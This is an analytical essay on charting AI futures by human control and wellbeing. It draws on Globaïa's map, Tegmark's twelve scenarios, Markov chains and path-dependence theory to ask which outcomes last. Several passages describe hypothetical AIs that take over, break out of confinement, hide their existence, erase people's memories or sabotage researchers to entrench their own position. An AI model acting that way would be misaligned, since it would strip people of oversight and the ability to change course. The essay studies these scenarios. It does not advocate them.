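# Maps of AI futures by human control and wellbeing: end states, trajectories and whether good outcomes last

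## What a control-by-wellbeing map shows

A control-by-wellbeing map plots each possible future with artificial intelligence as a point, with one axis for how much control humans keep over events and the other for how well humans fare. Such maps are part of a wider practice of thinking about AI through scenarios, which are short descriptions of how the world might look once machines match or exceed human abilities. Arguments about AI often confuse who is in charge with whether life is good, and a chart with two axes at least separates the two questions.

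A recent example is *How It Could Go*, an interactive web page by Globaïa, an organisation that makes data visualisations about the planet and its risks. It plots 34 futures, with human control on the horizontal axis and human wellbeing on the vertical axis. Twenty-six are ways for humans and AI to coexist, and the other eight are routes to an AI takeover, which the reader can lay over the first 26. Clicking on a dot opens a short narrative and a story that the scenario resembles.

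Globaïa concludes from the way the dots cluster that most of the scenarios involve surrendering control. This is true of the 34 scenarios on the map, but it is weak evidence about what is likely to happen, because the mapmakers chose which stories to include and the scenarios are not equally likely. Adding twenty more stories of human self-government would change the clustering without providing any new evidence about AI.

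### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The dots have a well-known forerunner in the twelve "aftermath scenarios" that the physicist Max Tegmark described in *Life 3.0* (2017). These are worlds that might follow the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as humans. Several of them also feature superintelligence, which *Life 3.0* defines as general intelligence far beyond the human level. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) points out that writers often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters here because in some of Tegmark's worlds humans stay in charge only because nobody has built a superintelligence.

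Tegmark opens his chapter with seven questions for the reader. Two come close to Globaïa's axes: whether humans or machines should be in control, and whether to maximise positive experiences, minimise suffering, or let the matter sort itself out. The other five, which a two-axis chart cannot also show, concern whether superintelligence should exist, whether humans should survive and in what form, whether AIs should be conscious, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and whether civilisation needs a purpose we would sympathise with.

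The axes divide the map into four quadrants. In *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, Conn (2017) summarises each of the twelve worlds in one line, and most of them can be placed in a quadrant with some judgement.

| Quadrant | Scenarios that fit |
|---|---|
| High control, high wellbeing | Egalitarian Utopia (no superintelligence, no property, a guaranteed income); Gatekeeper (a superintelligence that only prevents the creation of another); Enslaved God with good controllers |
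| High control, low wellbeing | 1984 (a human-led surveillance state that bans some AI research); Enslaved God with bad controllers |
| Low control, high wellbeing | Benevolent Dictator (an AI runs society and most people approve); Protector God (a hidden AI looks after people) |
| Low control, low wellbeing | Zookeeper (an AI keeps some unhappy humans); Conquerors (an AI gets rid of humans) |

Several scenarios are hard to place on the map. In Libertarian Utopia, humans keep property rights and some land of their own, but machines hold nearly all the wealth and power, and some people thrive while others may live in squalor. Reversion, a return to a pre-technological life in the style of the Amish, scores well or badly depending on what one thinks of that life. Descendants, Self-Destruction and, strictly speaking, Conquerors end with no humans, so there is no human wellbeing for the vertical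 axis to measure. A mapmaker can put extinction at the bottom by convention, but that is a value judgment and needs its own argument.

### Whose control, and whose wellbeing

The horizontal axis shows how much control humans have, but not which humans have it. In 1984 and in Enslaved God humans hold the power, but "humans" may mean a ministry or one person, and everybody else may have about as much say as they would under a machine. Collective control, where people direct events together, differs from individual control, where a person directs their own life. People can also have some individual control without collective control. Under the Benevolent Dictator, they choose among sectors devoted to art, knowledge, religion, gaming or plain pleasure, and can at first move between them whenever they like, but they have no say over the rules that apply everywhere.

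Control can also be formal, meaning a right on paper, or effective, meaning the ability to change what happens. Tegmark gives the humans of Libertarian Utopia full property rights, then lists ways they could still lose their land without anyone breaking a law. The machines could persuade them to sell in exchange for a life of luxury, or encourage political campaigns to lift the ban on sales in human-only zones. Even a firm opponent of the machines might sell some land to save a sick child.

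Protector God is hard to place on the chart. Its AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists. If an accidental nuclear war threatens, the AI averts it and people put the escape down to luck. The inhabitants would place their world at the right-hand edge of the chart, although their actual control puts it near the left. Globaïa's label, how much control humans retain, could refer to either felt or actual control. For a map of whole futures, the most useful reading is effective collective control, meaning whether humans together could change course if they wanted to.

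The vertical axis measures only human wellbeing, and a world's height on it doesn't show how that wellbeing is distributed. In one version of Tegmark's Enslaved God scenario, the AI's controllers live like gods while other people fight as gladiators for their entertainment. A world's height also depends on how the mapmaker defines wellbeing. The Benevolent Dictator scenario will be placed higher if wellbeing means pleasure than if it means purpose. Life there is pleasant, but many people come to find it meaningless because the AI has already solved every problem they might work on.

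Enslaved God could drop a long way down the chart if the AI's experience were counted, even though nothing would change for the humans in it. Tegmark observes that if a confined superintelligence is conscious, its confinement amounts to solitary imprisonment, and he raises a similar worry about the robots that do nearly all the work in Egalitarian Utopia. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, finds that most debate on AI ethics takes a human-centred viewpoint, and warns that developers could be creating AIs in a state of continuous suffering.

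### End states and trajectories

Suppose everyone agreed on what both axes measure. A dot would still say less about a future than it seems to.

A state is the condition of the world at one time. An end state is a state that someone describes as an outcome, without explaining how it arose or what follows. A trajectory is the sequence of states that a civilisation passes through. On the map, a trajectory would be a curve with dates along it. A dot is a single point on such a curve, without its date.

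Let x(t) be the full state of the world at time t, including who owns what, which machines exist, what their goals are, and which rivals remain. The map shows only two numbers computed from x, control c(x) and wellbeing w(x). What happens next depends on x, and many different worlds share the same pair (c, w), so two worlds can start at the same point on the map and move in opposite directions.

A position on the map doesn't show how long a state lasts, how the world got into it, what pressures act on it, or what can come after it. Tegmark discusses all four at some length in the prose of his chapter, so his scenarios are a fair test of how much a position leaves out.

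**Enslaved God.** Humans confine a superintelligence and use it to produce technology and wealth. Tegmark expects a world with several such AIs, controlled by competing humans, to be rather unstable and short-lived. Whoever believes they have the stronger AI has a reason to strike first, and the weaker side has a reason to cut corners on confinement to win. He gives no lifespan for a world with only one, but compares it with organisations, most of which fall apart after years or decades. He says only the Catholic Church has survived for two millennia.

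The Enslaved God scenario could come about in more than one way. A war between rival controllers could leave a single confined AI. In the story that opens the book, a secret company team called the Omegas builds a self-improving AI called Prometheus, keeps it off the internet and grows rich on its work. This leads to Enslaved God if Prometheus never gets out.

The pressures on this world come mostly from the human side. The AI offers its controllers ever more powerful technology, and their wisdom has to keep pace. Noble aims can turn into horrible ones within a few generations. Tegmark lists four balances that the controllers' government must strike:

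- a single leader is efficient, but power corrupts and succession is risky;
- power inside the group can concentrate through collusion, or scatter into bureaucracy;
- an open leadership lets outsiders, including the AI, change its values, while a closed one fails to learn;
- too much drift in goals turns utopia into dystopia, and too little leaves the controllers unable to adapt.

Failure can mean self-destruction, an AI breakout, or tyranny by the people who control a still-contained AI. In the last case, the control score need not fall.

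In **Benevolent Dictator**, a single superintelligence enforces rules that it designed to make humans flourish. Tegmark does not say how long this lasts. The AI bans weapons and rival superintelligences and watches everyone through a bracelet or an implant, so its subjects look very unlikely to remove it. How long it rules presumably depends on whether its goal stays fixed, which scores for human control and happiness don't measure. Discontent and boredom both put pressure on this world. Some people want more children than the AI allows, some scientists want to build their own superintelligence, and some people are outraged by what goes on in other sectors. Over time more and more people move to the sectors that give them any experience they want, and many end up regretting it. Wellbeing could sink for generations while the same dictator ruled with the same good intentions. Tegmark likens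 this Earth to a richly furnished zoo, and it may differ from Zookeeper mostly in how the residents feel about it.

How the world entered this state is the most telling of the four questions here, because the Omega story leads to three of the twelve scenarios. Keeping Prometheus confined leads to Enslaved God. If the Omegas learn how to make Prometheus want a flourishing human society and then hand over control, the result can be Benevolent Dictator. If they hand over control and Prometheus later hides and erases people's knowledge of its existence, the result can be Protector God. Enslaved God lies far from the other two on the control axis, but all three worlds share most of their history, which nobody could recover from their coordinates.

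**Gatekeeper.** This superintelligence has one goal, to prevent the creation of another superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. Tegmark introduces it as a fix for Egalitarian Utopia, so people who already live well would have to decide to build it, and that decision would probably be controversial. He thinks it might keep humans in charge "rather indefinitely", provided that the AI retains its goal while it improves itself. If researchers try to build a rival, the Gatekeeper first spreads ideas in praise of human self-determination, then discourages the researchers, then distracts them, and if all that fails it sabotages their work, perhaps by erasing their memories of it. Because it doesn't intervene in anything else, people could still cause enormous suffering or go extinct. If spreading through the cosmos requires a superintelligence, they may never leave the Solar System.

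Egalitarian Utopia without a Gatekeeper would sit close to this world on the map, perhaps at the same point, since in both worlds humans run their own affairs and robots keep them comfortable. But Tegmark warns that Egalitarian Utopia may be untenable in the long run, because technological progress would eventually produce a superintelligence and turn it into one of the other scenarios. The two worlds have opposite prospects because of whether a particular machine exists and what it aims at, and neither axis measures that.

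The exercise is still useful, because Tegmark wants readers to decide which future they prefer before they try to steer towards one. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017), a companion project, gives responses from the first 14,866 participants, including which of the twelve worlds they favoured. But a preference for Egalitarian Utopia means something different if the person expects it to last ten thousand years rather than fifty.

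### Reversal and speed

Globaïa makes one strong claim about movement. Its summary of the map says the downside scenarios are the ones that "cannot be reversed". True or not, this offers an answer to the fourth question, because it means that no path leads back out of those scenarios. A scenario's height on the wellbeing axis can't show this. Irreversibility is already part of the definition in Globaïa's *Existential Risks*, which describes an existential risk as a threat that could cause human extinction or irreversibly destroy our potential to flourish.

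Other writers tie irreversibility to the control axis instead. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that once someone activates a superintelligence without having solved alignment (the problem of giving it the intended goals), humans can never reassert control or change its goals. In this view, the loss of control makes the step final, and low wellbeing follows from it. Tegmark's scenarios fit neither pattern neatly. The Benevolent Dictator looks as hard to remove as any tyrant, but wellbeing under it is high. Technological progress is "forever stymied" under the Gatekeeper, where humans are both well off and largely in charge. In the *1984* scenario, a human government permanently halts progress towards superintelligence. Permanence appears in at least three quadrants of his map, so readers can't infer it from a scenario's quadrant.

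How humans lose control may also matter. *On visions of a good future for humanity* raises the possibility that loss of control starts out partial and voluntary, then suddenly becomes permanent and coercive. On the chart, the partial, voluntary stage is a small move to the left that looks much like any other small loss of control.

Globaïa's page has a separate chart for the speed of "takeoff", the passage from human-level to superintelligent AI. It arranges 17 scenarios from safest to most dangerous, ranging from a transition over decades to a leap within days. According to the caption, speed is the variable that decides whether people can correct their mistakes or only regret them. Speed therefore bears directly on which outcomes are irreversible, but the outcome map doesn't show it. Tegmark argues that a rapid intelligence explosion probably leads to a single world power, while one that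 takes years or decades is more likely to leave many independent powers in balance. If he is right, the speed of the transition helps determine which of the map's 34 outcomes are possible.

Charts can show movement. *Investigating Alternative Futures* uses a flowchart in which human and ethical factors form branches that lead to five worlds, two relatively desirable and three dire. A map by Globaïa shows planetary futures as a journey over uneven ground, with a fan of possible futures at every fork. It also includes a current that carries the traveller along and "attractors", described in the legend as traps that pull and do not let go.

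## Transient, metastable, attracting and absorbing outcomes

Globaïa's description of attractors does not distinguish between states that pull a civilisation back after a disturbance and states that are impossible to leave. A civilisation can return to a state after a small disturbance but leave it after a large one. Human extinction is impossible to leave, but a healthy population does not move towards it after every setback. Distinguishing these properties requires some terms from probability theory and from the study of dynamical systems, which are systems that change over time according to fixed rules.

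### How long a state lasts

A state's hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that it will end, given that it still holds. The simplest assumption is that this rate is constant, so the state ends each decade with probability q, however long it has already lasted. Its chance of surviving n decades is then (1 − q)^n, and its expected duration is 1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … = 1/q decades.

With q at 2%, such a state lasts 50 decades, or 500 years, on average, but durations vary widely. It has an 82% chance of lasting a century and a 36% chance of lasting the full 500 years. Half of all such states end within about 350 years.

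Any constant hazard above zero makes an eventual end certain, because the chance of surviving n periods, (1 − q)^n, shrinks towards zero as n grows. A world has a chance of lasting for ever only if its hazard is zero or falls fast enough over time. A small constant hazard gives a metastable state, which lasts long compared with ordinary events but eventually ends. Whether a state lasts long depends on the comparison, since five centuries is much longer than a term of office but much shorter than the time it would take to settle a galaxy.

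### The same points with opposite futures

The usual tool for following a civilisation from one state to another is a Markov chain, a process that moves in steps among a set of states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Kemeny and Snell (1976), in *Finite Markov Chains*, sort these states into transient sets, which the process never re-enters after leaving, and ergodic sets, which it never leaves after entering. An absorbing state is an ergodic set with a single member, so a process that enters it stays there with probability 1.

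In an illustrative chain with steps of a decade and invented probabilities, a world with high control and high wellbeing (G) has a 2% chance per step of falling to high control and low wellbeing (P), and P has a 10% chance of returning to G. Over a long period, moves from G to P must balance moves back, so if g is the share of time in G, then 0.02g = 0.10(1 − g), and g is about 83%. Every spell in G ends, after 50 decades on average, but the civilisation always returns to G, and likewise to P, so neither state is transient.

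The long-run share of time in G falls to zero if each decade in P also carries a 1% chance of moving to L, an absorbing state with low control and low wellbeing. This happens even though G still has its 2% chance of falling and P still has its 10% chance of recovery. Kemeny and Snell prove this kind of result by bounding the chance of escape. If the process has a probability of at least p of reaching an ergodic set within n steps from any state, its chance of still being outside after kn steps is at most (1 − p)^k. In this chain, the quickest way from G to L takes two decades and has probability 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.0002. The chance of avoiding L for 2k decades is therefore at most 0.9998^k, which goes to zero very slowly as k grows.

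LibreTexts' textbook chapter *Absorbing Markov Chains* gives the standard method for calculating how long absorption takes. Q is the matrix of probabilities of moving among the transient states, and I is the identity matrix. The matrix N = (I − Q)⁻¹ gives the expected number of steps the process spends in each transient state before absorption. Starting from G, the process spends an expected 550 decades in G and 100 in P, so absorption takes 650 decades on average.

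The same figures can be derived without matrices. A stay in P ends in recovery ten times out of eleven and otherwise in L, so the civilisation has, on average, eleven spells in G of 50 decades each and eleven in P of about nine decades each. If a, b and c are the probabilities of falling, recovering and leaking to L, the expected time to absorption from G is (a + b + c)/(ac). Halving c to 0.5% would nearly double this time, to 1,250 decades.

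G has the same coordinates, hazard and average spell in both chains, but the two futures are opposite. A new exit from a neighbouring state made G transient. The inhabitants would struggle to notice, because the chance of having reached L is under 1% after a century and about 13% after a thousand years. If it has not yet been absorbed, a civilisation in the leaky chain will after a while be in G about 84% of the time, against 83% in the chain with no leak, so even a long and accurate historical record could fit both.

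The word "absorbing" calls for some caution, because the long-run result depends heavily on whether the probability of leaving L is zero or tiny. The table shows the effect of a small chance of returning from L to P.

| What lies beyond P | Average spell in G | Long-run share of time in G |
|---|---|---|
| No exit to L | 50 decades | 83% |
| L, with a 0.1% chance of return per decade | 50 decades | 31% |
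| L, with a 0.01% chance of return per decade | 50 decades | 5% |
| L, with no return | 50 decades | 0% |

The last three rows look almost the same for the first thousand years, so the difference between them matters mainly to people who care about the whole future.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe one candidate for an absorbing state, permanent human disempowerment, in which humanity loses both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and every realistic means of restoring it. Delegating decisions to machines does not alone meet this condition, because people may keep the legal right to decide, the option of replacing a system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Each of these gives a positive probability of leaving the state. To show that a state is absorbing, it is therefore not enough to give it a low score for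 human control; one must also argue that no such way out remains. Sienicki and Sienicki add that this kind of disempowerment could coexist with material prosperity, so an absorbing state could score high on wellbeing.

A process could also have more than one absorbing state, and then its starting point affects where it ends up. LibreTexts gives the example of a man who wanders at random along four blocks, with his home at one end and a bar at the other, and stays at whichever he reaches first. He ends up at home with probability 3/4 if he starts from the corner next to it, and with probability 1/2 if he starts from the middle corner. The same method works for the chain of futures. Suppose that G, besides falling to P, has a 0.2% chance per decade of becoming permanent. A civilisation that starts in G then has a 52% chance of ending in the permanent good state and a 48% chance of ending in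 L. If it starts in P, the chances are 48% and 52%. Without that 0.2% chance, which is about one in five thousand per year, the civilisation would be certain to end in L.

### When a quadrant can count as one state

The chain treats "high control, high wellbeing" as one state with one probability of leaving it. But a quadrant contains many different worlds, and merging them is safe only if the chain is lumpable. A chain whose states are divided into blocks is lumpable if, for any two blocks A and B, every state in A has the same total probability of moving into B. The process that records only the current block is then also a Markov chain, and merging loses only the information about what happens inside each block.

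*Inferring Cooperativity From Pooled Measurements* (2026) applies the idea to states that consist of several numbers, and merges all states whose numbers have the same sum. A wellbeing score that adds up individual welfare likewise merges worlds with the same total. A society of contented people can have the same total as a society split between very happy and very unhappy people, but the two need not have the same chance of revolution.

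People might live equally well in a world where they elect their rulers and in one ruled by a kindly autocrat. Both worlds belong in the top-right quadrant if control means that humans rather than machines decide, which is the reading used to place the surveillance state of *1984* on the high-control side. If control means that people together could change course, the autocrat's world moves to the left and the map shows part of the difference between the two.

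Suppose the elected world has a 1% chance per decade of falling into low wellbeing, since voters can remove a bad government before it does much harm, and the autocrat's world has a 10% chance, since the heir may not be kind. These numbers are invented too, but any pair of unequal numbers breaks the condition. If each world is equally likely at the start and neither turns into the other, the chance of leaving the quadrant in the first decade is 5.5%. For a world still there after a century, the chance is 3.5% per decade, and after three centuries it is 1.5%. The chance declines because most of the autocracies have fallen into low wellbeing, not because either kind of world has become safer. The longer a world has stayed in the quadrant, the more likely it is to be an elected one.

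Kemeny and Snell give the general reason why history matters once states have been merged. Knowing the current block doesn't settle which state inside it the process is in, and earlier events change the odds. In their example, two of three states form a block. For one starting point, the chance of leaving the block on the next step is zero after the process has spent one step there and 35/48 after it has spent two, even though the merged record shows the same block both times.

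The past can also become irrelevant in a second way, which Kemeny and Snell call weak lumpability. The states in a block may have different exit probabilities, as long as every possible history leaves the same mix of them. In the two-world example, something would have to keep replacing the autocracies that fail, so that the quadrant always contained the same proportion of each. Whether this condition holds depends on where the process starts.

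Lumpability requires the probabilities of leaving to match for each destination, not just in total. Suppose both worlds leave the quadrant with probability 1% per decade. The elected world leaves by voting to hand power to a benevolent AI, which moves it to low control with high wellbeing. The autocrat's world leaves through a cruel successor, which moves it to high control with low wellbeing. Tegmark's Gatekeeper and Egalitarian Utopia, which can share a point, fail this requirement in much the same way.

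One fix is to split the quadrant into separate states for elections and autocracy, and to keep splitting until the worlds in each block behave alike, but this soon produces more states than anyone can estimate probabilities for. *On the lumpability of tree-valued Markov chains* (2024) describes a compromise for chains with no partition that meets the condition exactly, which is to accept a lumping error below a small constant ε. If elections and autocracy had exit probabilities of 1% and 1.1%, a mapmaker could merge them with little loss of accuracy over a few centuries, but if the probabilities were 1% and 10%, the merged figure would be badly wrong for both.

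### Attractors, basins and random disturbances

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, towards which a system returns from nearby positions. The positions from which it returns form the attractor's basin. A Markov chain gives the probability of moving from one state to another but does not define which states are near each other, so it cannot identify attractors by itself.

In a simple model, x is the share of important public decisions that people effectively control, from 0 to 1, and it changes over time at the rate x(1 − x)(x − 0.4). The rate is zero at 0, 0.4 and 1, so a system exactly at any of these values stays there. Control grows between 0.4 and 1 and shrinks between 0 and 0.4. The attractors are therefore 0 and 1, and 0.4 is the threshold between their basins. If a shock reduces control from 1 to 0.45, control recovers by itself, but if the shock reduces it to 0.35, control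 keeps shrinking after the shock ends. Worlds at 0.41 and 0.39 would be almost indistinguishable on a control-by-wellbeing map, but control would grow toward 1 in the first and shrink toward 0 in the second.

Without outside disturbances, a system that reaches either attractor in this model stays there. If random shocks are large enough to push the system across the threshold, both attractors are only metastable. An attractor can also be a cycle rather than a single unchanging condition, such as an economy that swings between boom and slump and returns to the same cycle after a war. The cycle is stable, even though the people living through it may find their lives very unsteady.

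*Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, by Foster and Young, introduced a concept of stability that describes where a system with several attractors spends its time when small random disturbances never stop. A state is stochastically stable if the long-run probability of finding the system near it does not go to zero as the disturbances become very small. The paper showed that this differs from the stability of an attractor.

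The stag hunt, a standard game about trust, shows how this works. In a group of 20 hunters, one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do. One who hunts stag gets 4 if his partner does too, and nothing otherwise. Stag is the better choice only if more than three-quarters of the group are hunting stag. Each round, every hunter picks the better reply to what the group did in the previous round, but makes a mistake with small probability ε. Everyone hunting stag is an attractor, and so is everyone hunting hare.

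Tipping the group from stag to hare takes six mistakes in the same round, and tipping it back takes sixteen. The probabilities of these events are of the order of ε^6 and ε^16. The ratio of the second to the first is of the order of ε^10, so it goes to zero as mistakes become rare, and so does the share of time the group spends hunting stag. Although everyone prefers the stag outcome, only the hare outcome is stochastically stable.

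Cooperation on stag, the better outcome, breaks down about once in 3,000 rounds when people err 5% of the time and about once in 30 million when they err 1% of the time. Fewer errors make each spell of cooperation far longer but reduce the share of rounds spent cooperating in the long run, because recoveries become even rarer than breakdowns. For a civilisation with a horizon of a few thousand rounds, the length of the first spell may be more useful than the long-run share. The stochastically stable outcome could also be different if large coordinated switches were easier than independent errors.

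### Stable and bad

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to AI. They argue that most coordination problems have several self-reinforcing patterns of behaviour, some better than others, and the danger is that society settles into a bad one. A powerful AI system changes which strategies are available and which are rewarded. Small details of its release, such as timing or scale, may then determine which pattern society settles into, and getting out may be difficult or impossible.

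Trivedi and colleagues give a hypothetical example from radiology. Junior doctors train on scans that an AI has already annotated, and senior doctors lose skill through disuse. Both then confirm the AI's suggestions, and the AI learns from the confirmations. Each step makes the next more likely, so the arrangement could be very stable even as doctors lose the capacity for independent judgment. Trivedi and colleagues add that the equilibrium itself moves, since people, institutions and other AI systems keep adapting. The edge of a basin can therefore shift even when a society's own position stays the same.

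*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) uses a simulation to quantify a bad attractor. In the simulation, human viability, AI development, governance and conflict change together. Humans and AI benefit each other, governance restrains conflict, and lopsided relations between humans and AI increase it. A "coexistence index" is high when the first three quantities are all high and conflict is low.

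With the baseline settings, the model settles at a coexistence index of 0.991. Without governance, the index is 0.320 and conflict is about six times as high. Chakraborty then applied shocks to trust, physical conditions and governance in each version. The governed system recovered within 4.0 to 7.4 units of model time. The ungoverned system also appeared to recover quickly, but Chakraborty warns that this is misleading, because recovery time measures the return to the state before the shock, which for the ungoverned system was one of low coexistence and high conflict. In a separate comparison in the same paper, the ungoverned system took longer to recover than the governed one, 41.4 units against 23.2, so its recovery speed depends on the test, although the state it returns to is poor in either case.

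Too much governance also failed. It prevented AI domination but left the index at 0.352, and recovery from a shock to governance took 85 time units. The score is low partly because the index counts AI development as a good, which a reader who cares only about human control and wellbeing need not accept.

Chakraborty also ran the model from a 35 × 35 grid of initial levels of AI development and governance. It reached coexistence from 52.5% of the starting points, AI domination from 40.5%, and a lock-in with little benefit for anyone from 7.0%. These percentages are shares of the grid, not probabilities. Extending the grid to higher starting levels of AI development would probably increase the share that ends in domination, without any change to the model. The clustering of dots on Globaïa's map has the same weakness.

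The paper's theorems don't settle the matter either. They prove that the system converges on a single equilibrium from every starting point when the stabilising terms in the equations outweigh the mutual benefits. The conclusion that more governance makes this condition easier to meet follows from Chakraborty's choice to include governance as a stabilising term. The guarantee also can't apply where the same equations lead to three different outcomes from different starting points.

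Chakraborty describes the experiments as tests of a stylised model, "not empirical measurements", and nobody has fitted the parameters to a real society. The experiments can't show that an ungoverned world would end in domination, or how much governance would be too much. But one model with chosen parameters is enough to provide a counterexample to the idea that a society that recovers from shocks must be in good condition, and the experiments do provide one.

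## Path dependence and irreversibility

A process is path dependent if its long-run outcome depends on earlier chance events or the order in which events happened. A change is irreversible if nothing later can undo it. Either can occur without the other, but warnings that AI could set the world on a course it can't leave often conflate them.

The chain of futures with G, P and L shows irreversibility without path dependence. Because L was its only absorbing state, it was certain to end there whatever happened on the way. The economic historian Paul David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, calls a process of this type "pre-destined" and reserves "path dependent" for processes whose history has a lasting effect on their outcomes. The chain became path dependent only when G could also become permanent, because luck then affected which of two final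 states the civilisation reached. William MacAskill uses "persistent path-dependence" for cases where the influence of early events also lasts for an extremely long time.

Railway gauges, the widths between the rails, show path dependence without irreversibility. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert traces the most common gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to the coal tramway near Newcastle where the engineer George Stephenson gained his early experience. His rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway proposed 5 feet 6 inches, and if they had won, much of the world might have used that gauge instead. North American railways widely used six gauges by the 1870s but later converted to one, and Britain's Great Western Railway gave up its own gauge in 1892. Railways could therefore change gauge, at some expense, but early choices still influenced the outcome, because wherever railways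 settled on one gauge, it was one of the earliest.

A process can depend on its history forever even if someone could undo a particular result. David describes path-dependent processes as "non-reversible", which seems to conflict with this, but his definition concerns what a process does in the long run. If a process regularly undid every result by itself, its past would eventually stop mattering.

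### How early accidents grow

The Pólya urn is a simple model of path dependence. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls swings about at first, then settles at a random value. From this starting point, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

Early draws matter most. The first moves the red share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. Red has a 75% chance of holding the majority in the long run if the first draw is red, and a 98% chance if the first five are all red. A long streak of blue draws could still bring the share back to half, but the streak would have to be longer as the urn fills.

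Neither colour ever takes over the basic urn completely. Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how one option can take over when technologies improve as more people adopt them. In Puffert's numerical version, some people value technology A at 10 and B at 8 before anyone has adopted either, and others have the opposite preference. Each technology gains 1 in value for every ten people who have already adopted it. Once A leads by more than 20 adoptions, even people who naturally prefer B do better with A, so everyone chooses A from then on.

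If each new arrival is equally likely to be of either type, the lead changes like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses. One type is certain to lead by 21 eventually, after 441 arrivals on average, but which type does so is random.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) offered the standard keyboard as a real case of path dependence. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its typebars from jamming, and Remington took on its manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters with more sensible keyboards and no typebars to jam.

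In David's account, touch typing gave QWERTY the decisive advantage. Teachers of the method, which appeared late in the 1880s, used Remington's layout from the start. This gave offices a reason to buy machines with the layout typists knew, which in turn gave more typists a reason to learn it. David lists three conditions for this: machines and skills had to match, the system became cheaper to use as it spread, and investments in it were hard to undo. Switching layouts was easy for manufacturers but hard for trained typists. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

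### How often is the result an avoidable mistake?

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that the past shapes present choices but doubt that it often causes avoidable harm. An accident may select one of several equally good options, which leaves nobody worse off. People may also choose something that turns out badly for reasons they couldn't have known. They count an outcome as a market failure only when it is inefficient and remediable, meaning that people could have known of a better one and had a feasible way to reach it. They argue that such cases are very hard to establish.

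Replacing the QWERTY keyboard doesn't seem to be worth the cost. David cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout paid for itself within ten days. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that such claims rested on dubious experiments, and they cited studies that give Dvorak an advantage of 2% to 6% at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts the advantage at about 10%. Puffert, who defends the idea of path dependence, accepts that the cost of switching would outweigh the benefit.

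Liebowitz and Margolis also objected to a second version of Arthur's model, in which everyone has the same preferences. A is worth 10 at the start and B only 4, but B improves three times as fast with adoption and would overtake A after 30 adoptions. If each person looks only at the payoff on arrival, everyone chooses A. Chance plays no part, since the order in which people arrive makes no difference. A hundred people get a total of 1,495 from A, whereas B would have given them 1,885. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and recover the money later.

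This remedy needs an owner with good foresight. Nobody owned a railway gauge in this sense, and the early builders didn't foresee how much traffic would cross between their networks. But Arthur found that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely, because people adopt the technology they expect to win.

Puffert's best candidate for a remediable mistake is Britain's small coal wagons, which remained in use until the mid-twentieth century. He cites the historian Scott's estimate that larger wagons and modern equipment would have cut railway operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulations protected those owners, and the railways would have saved little until they had replaced much of the fleet. After the Second World War the government nationalised the railways and collieries, and a remedy soon followed.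 The case appears to meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test, although Scott didn't work out whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the institutions earlier.

The objection is a good reason to distrust stories of bad technology winning by accident. It is weaker against worries about AI futures, because Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) limit their negative finding to private markets and say that less is known elsewhere. Coups, wars and transfers of political power happen mostly outside markets. A company can profit from steering customers towards a better product, but nobody can charge people who will live in a thousand years for making their lives better.

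Their standard also measures whether people made an avoidable mistake, which is different from how bad the result is. A civilisation that destroyed itself through an error nobody could have foreseen would not count as inefficient by their definition. Knowing what would stop people from escaping a bad outcome is more useful for comparing futures.

### What prevents a return

Three different obstacles can make a change irreversible:

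- **Loss:** what has gone cannot be remade.
- **Inability:** some people want to go back, but nobody has the means.
- **Unwillingness:** those who could go back don't want to.

Human extinction is the clearest case of loss. Surviving machines that had kept human genomes might be able to make new humans, but they could not restore the people who died or most of what those people knew. Unwillingness is usually less final than loss or inability, since rulers die and people change their minds. Inability can end if someone finds a new way to resist or gains an ally.

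The obstacle may depend on who is trying to return, and it can change over time.

| Move on the map | What prevents a return |
|---|---|
| From high control and high wellbeing to low control and high wellbeing, because people let a benevolent AI govern | Unwillingness at first, then inability if the AI protects its position or people forget how to govern |
| From high control and high wellbeing to high control and low wellbeing, because a small group seizes the state | Unwillingness among the rulers and inability among their subjects |
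| From low control and high wellbeing to low control and low wellbeing, because the AI's goals change | Inability |
| From any quadrant to extinction | Loss |

Globaïa's claim that the downside scenarios are the irreversible ones is too broad, because some bad outcomes can be reversed. A tyranny run by humans has low wellbeing, but it may end when the ruler dies and the successors want something else. Spain held free elections in 1977, less than two years after Franco's death. Low wellbeing doesn't by itself make a tyranny permanent, though a better-equipped one might last much longer.

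Tegmark's Gatekeeper is a good outcome that may be impossible to leave. If it works as designed, people couldn't build another superintelligence even if they voted unanimously to do so.

If control means that people together could change course, a world they could not change in any respect must score low on control, however pleasant it is. People under a Gatekeeper score high only because the machine leaves almost everything else to them. A future with full human control can therefore last only if people remain able to leave it and keep deciding to stay, so unwillingness is the only one of the three obstacles compatible with full control.

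Globaïa's claim points to a real asymmetry. Extinction needs no upkeep, while a Gatekeeper has to keep working and retain its goal, and a free society has to keep persuading its members to support it. The most secure permanent outcome on the map is therefore extinction, which is a bad one. This doesn't mean that all bad outcomes are permanent, or that only bad ones are.

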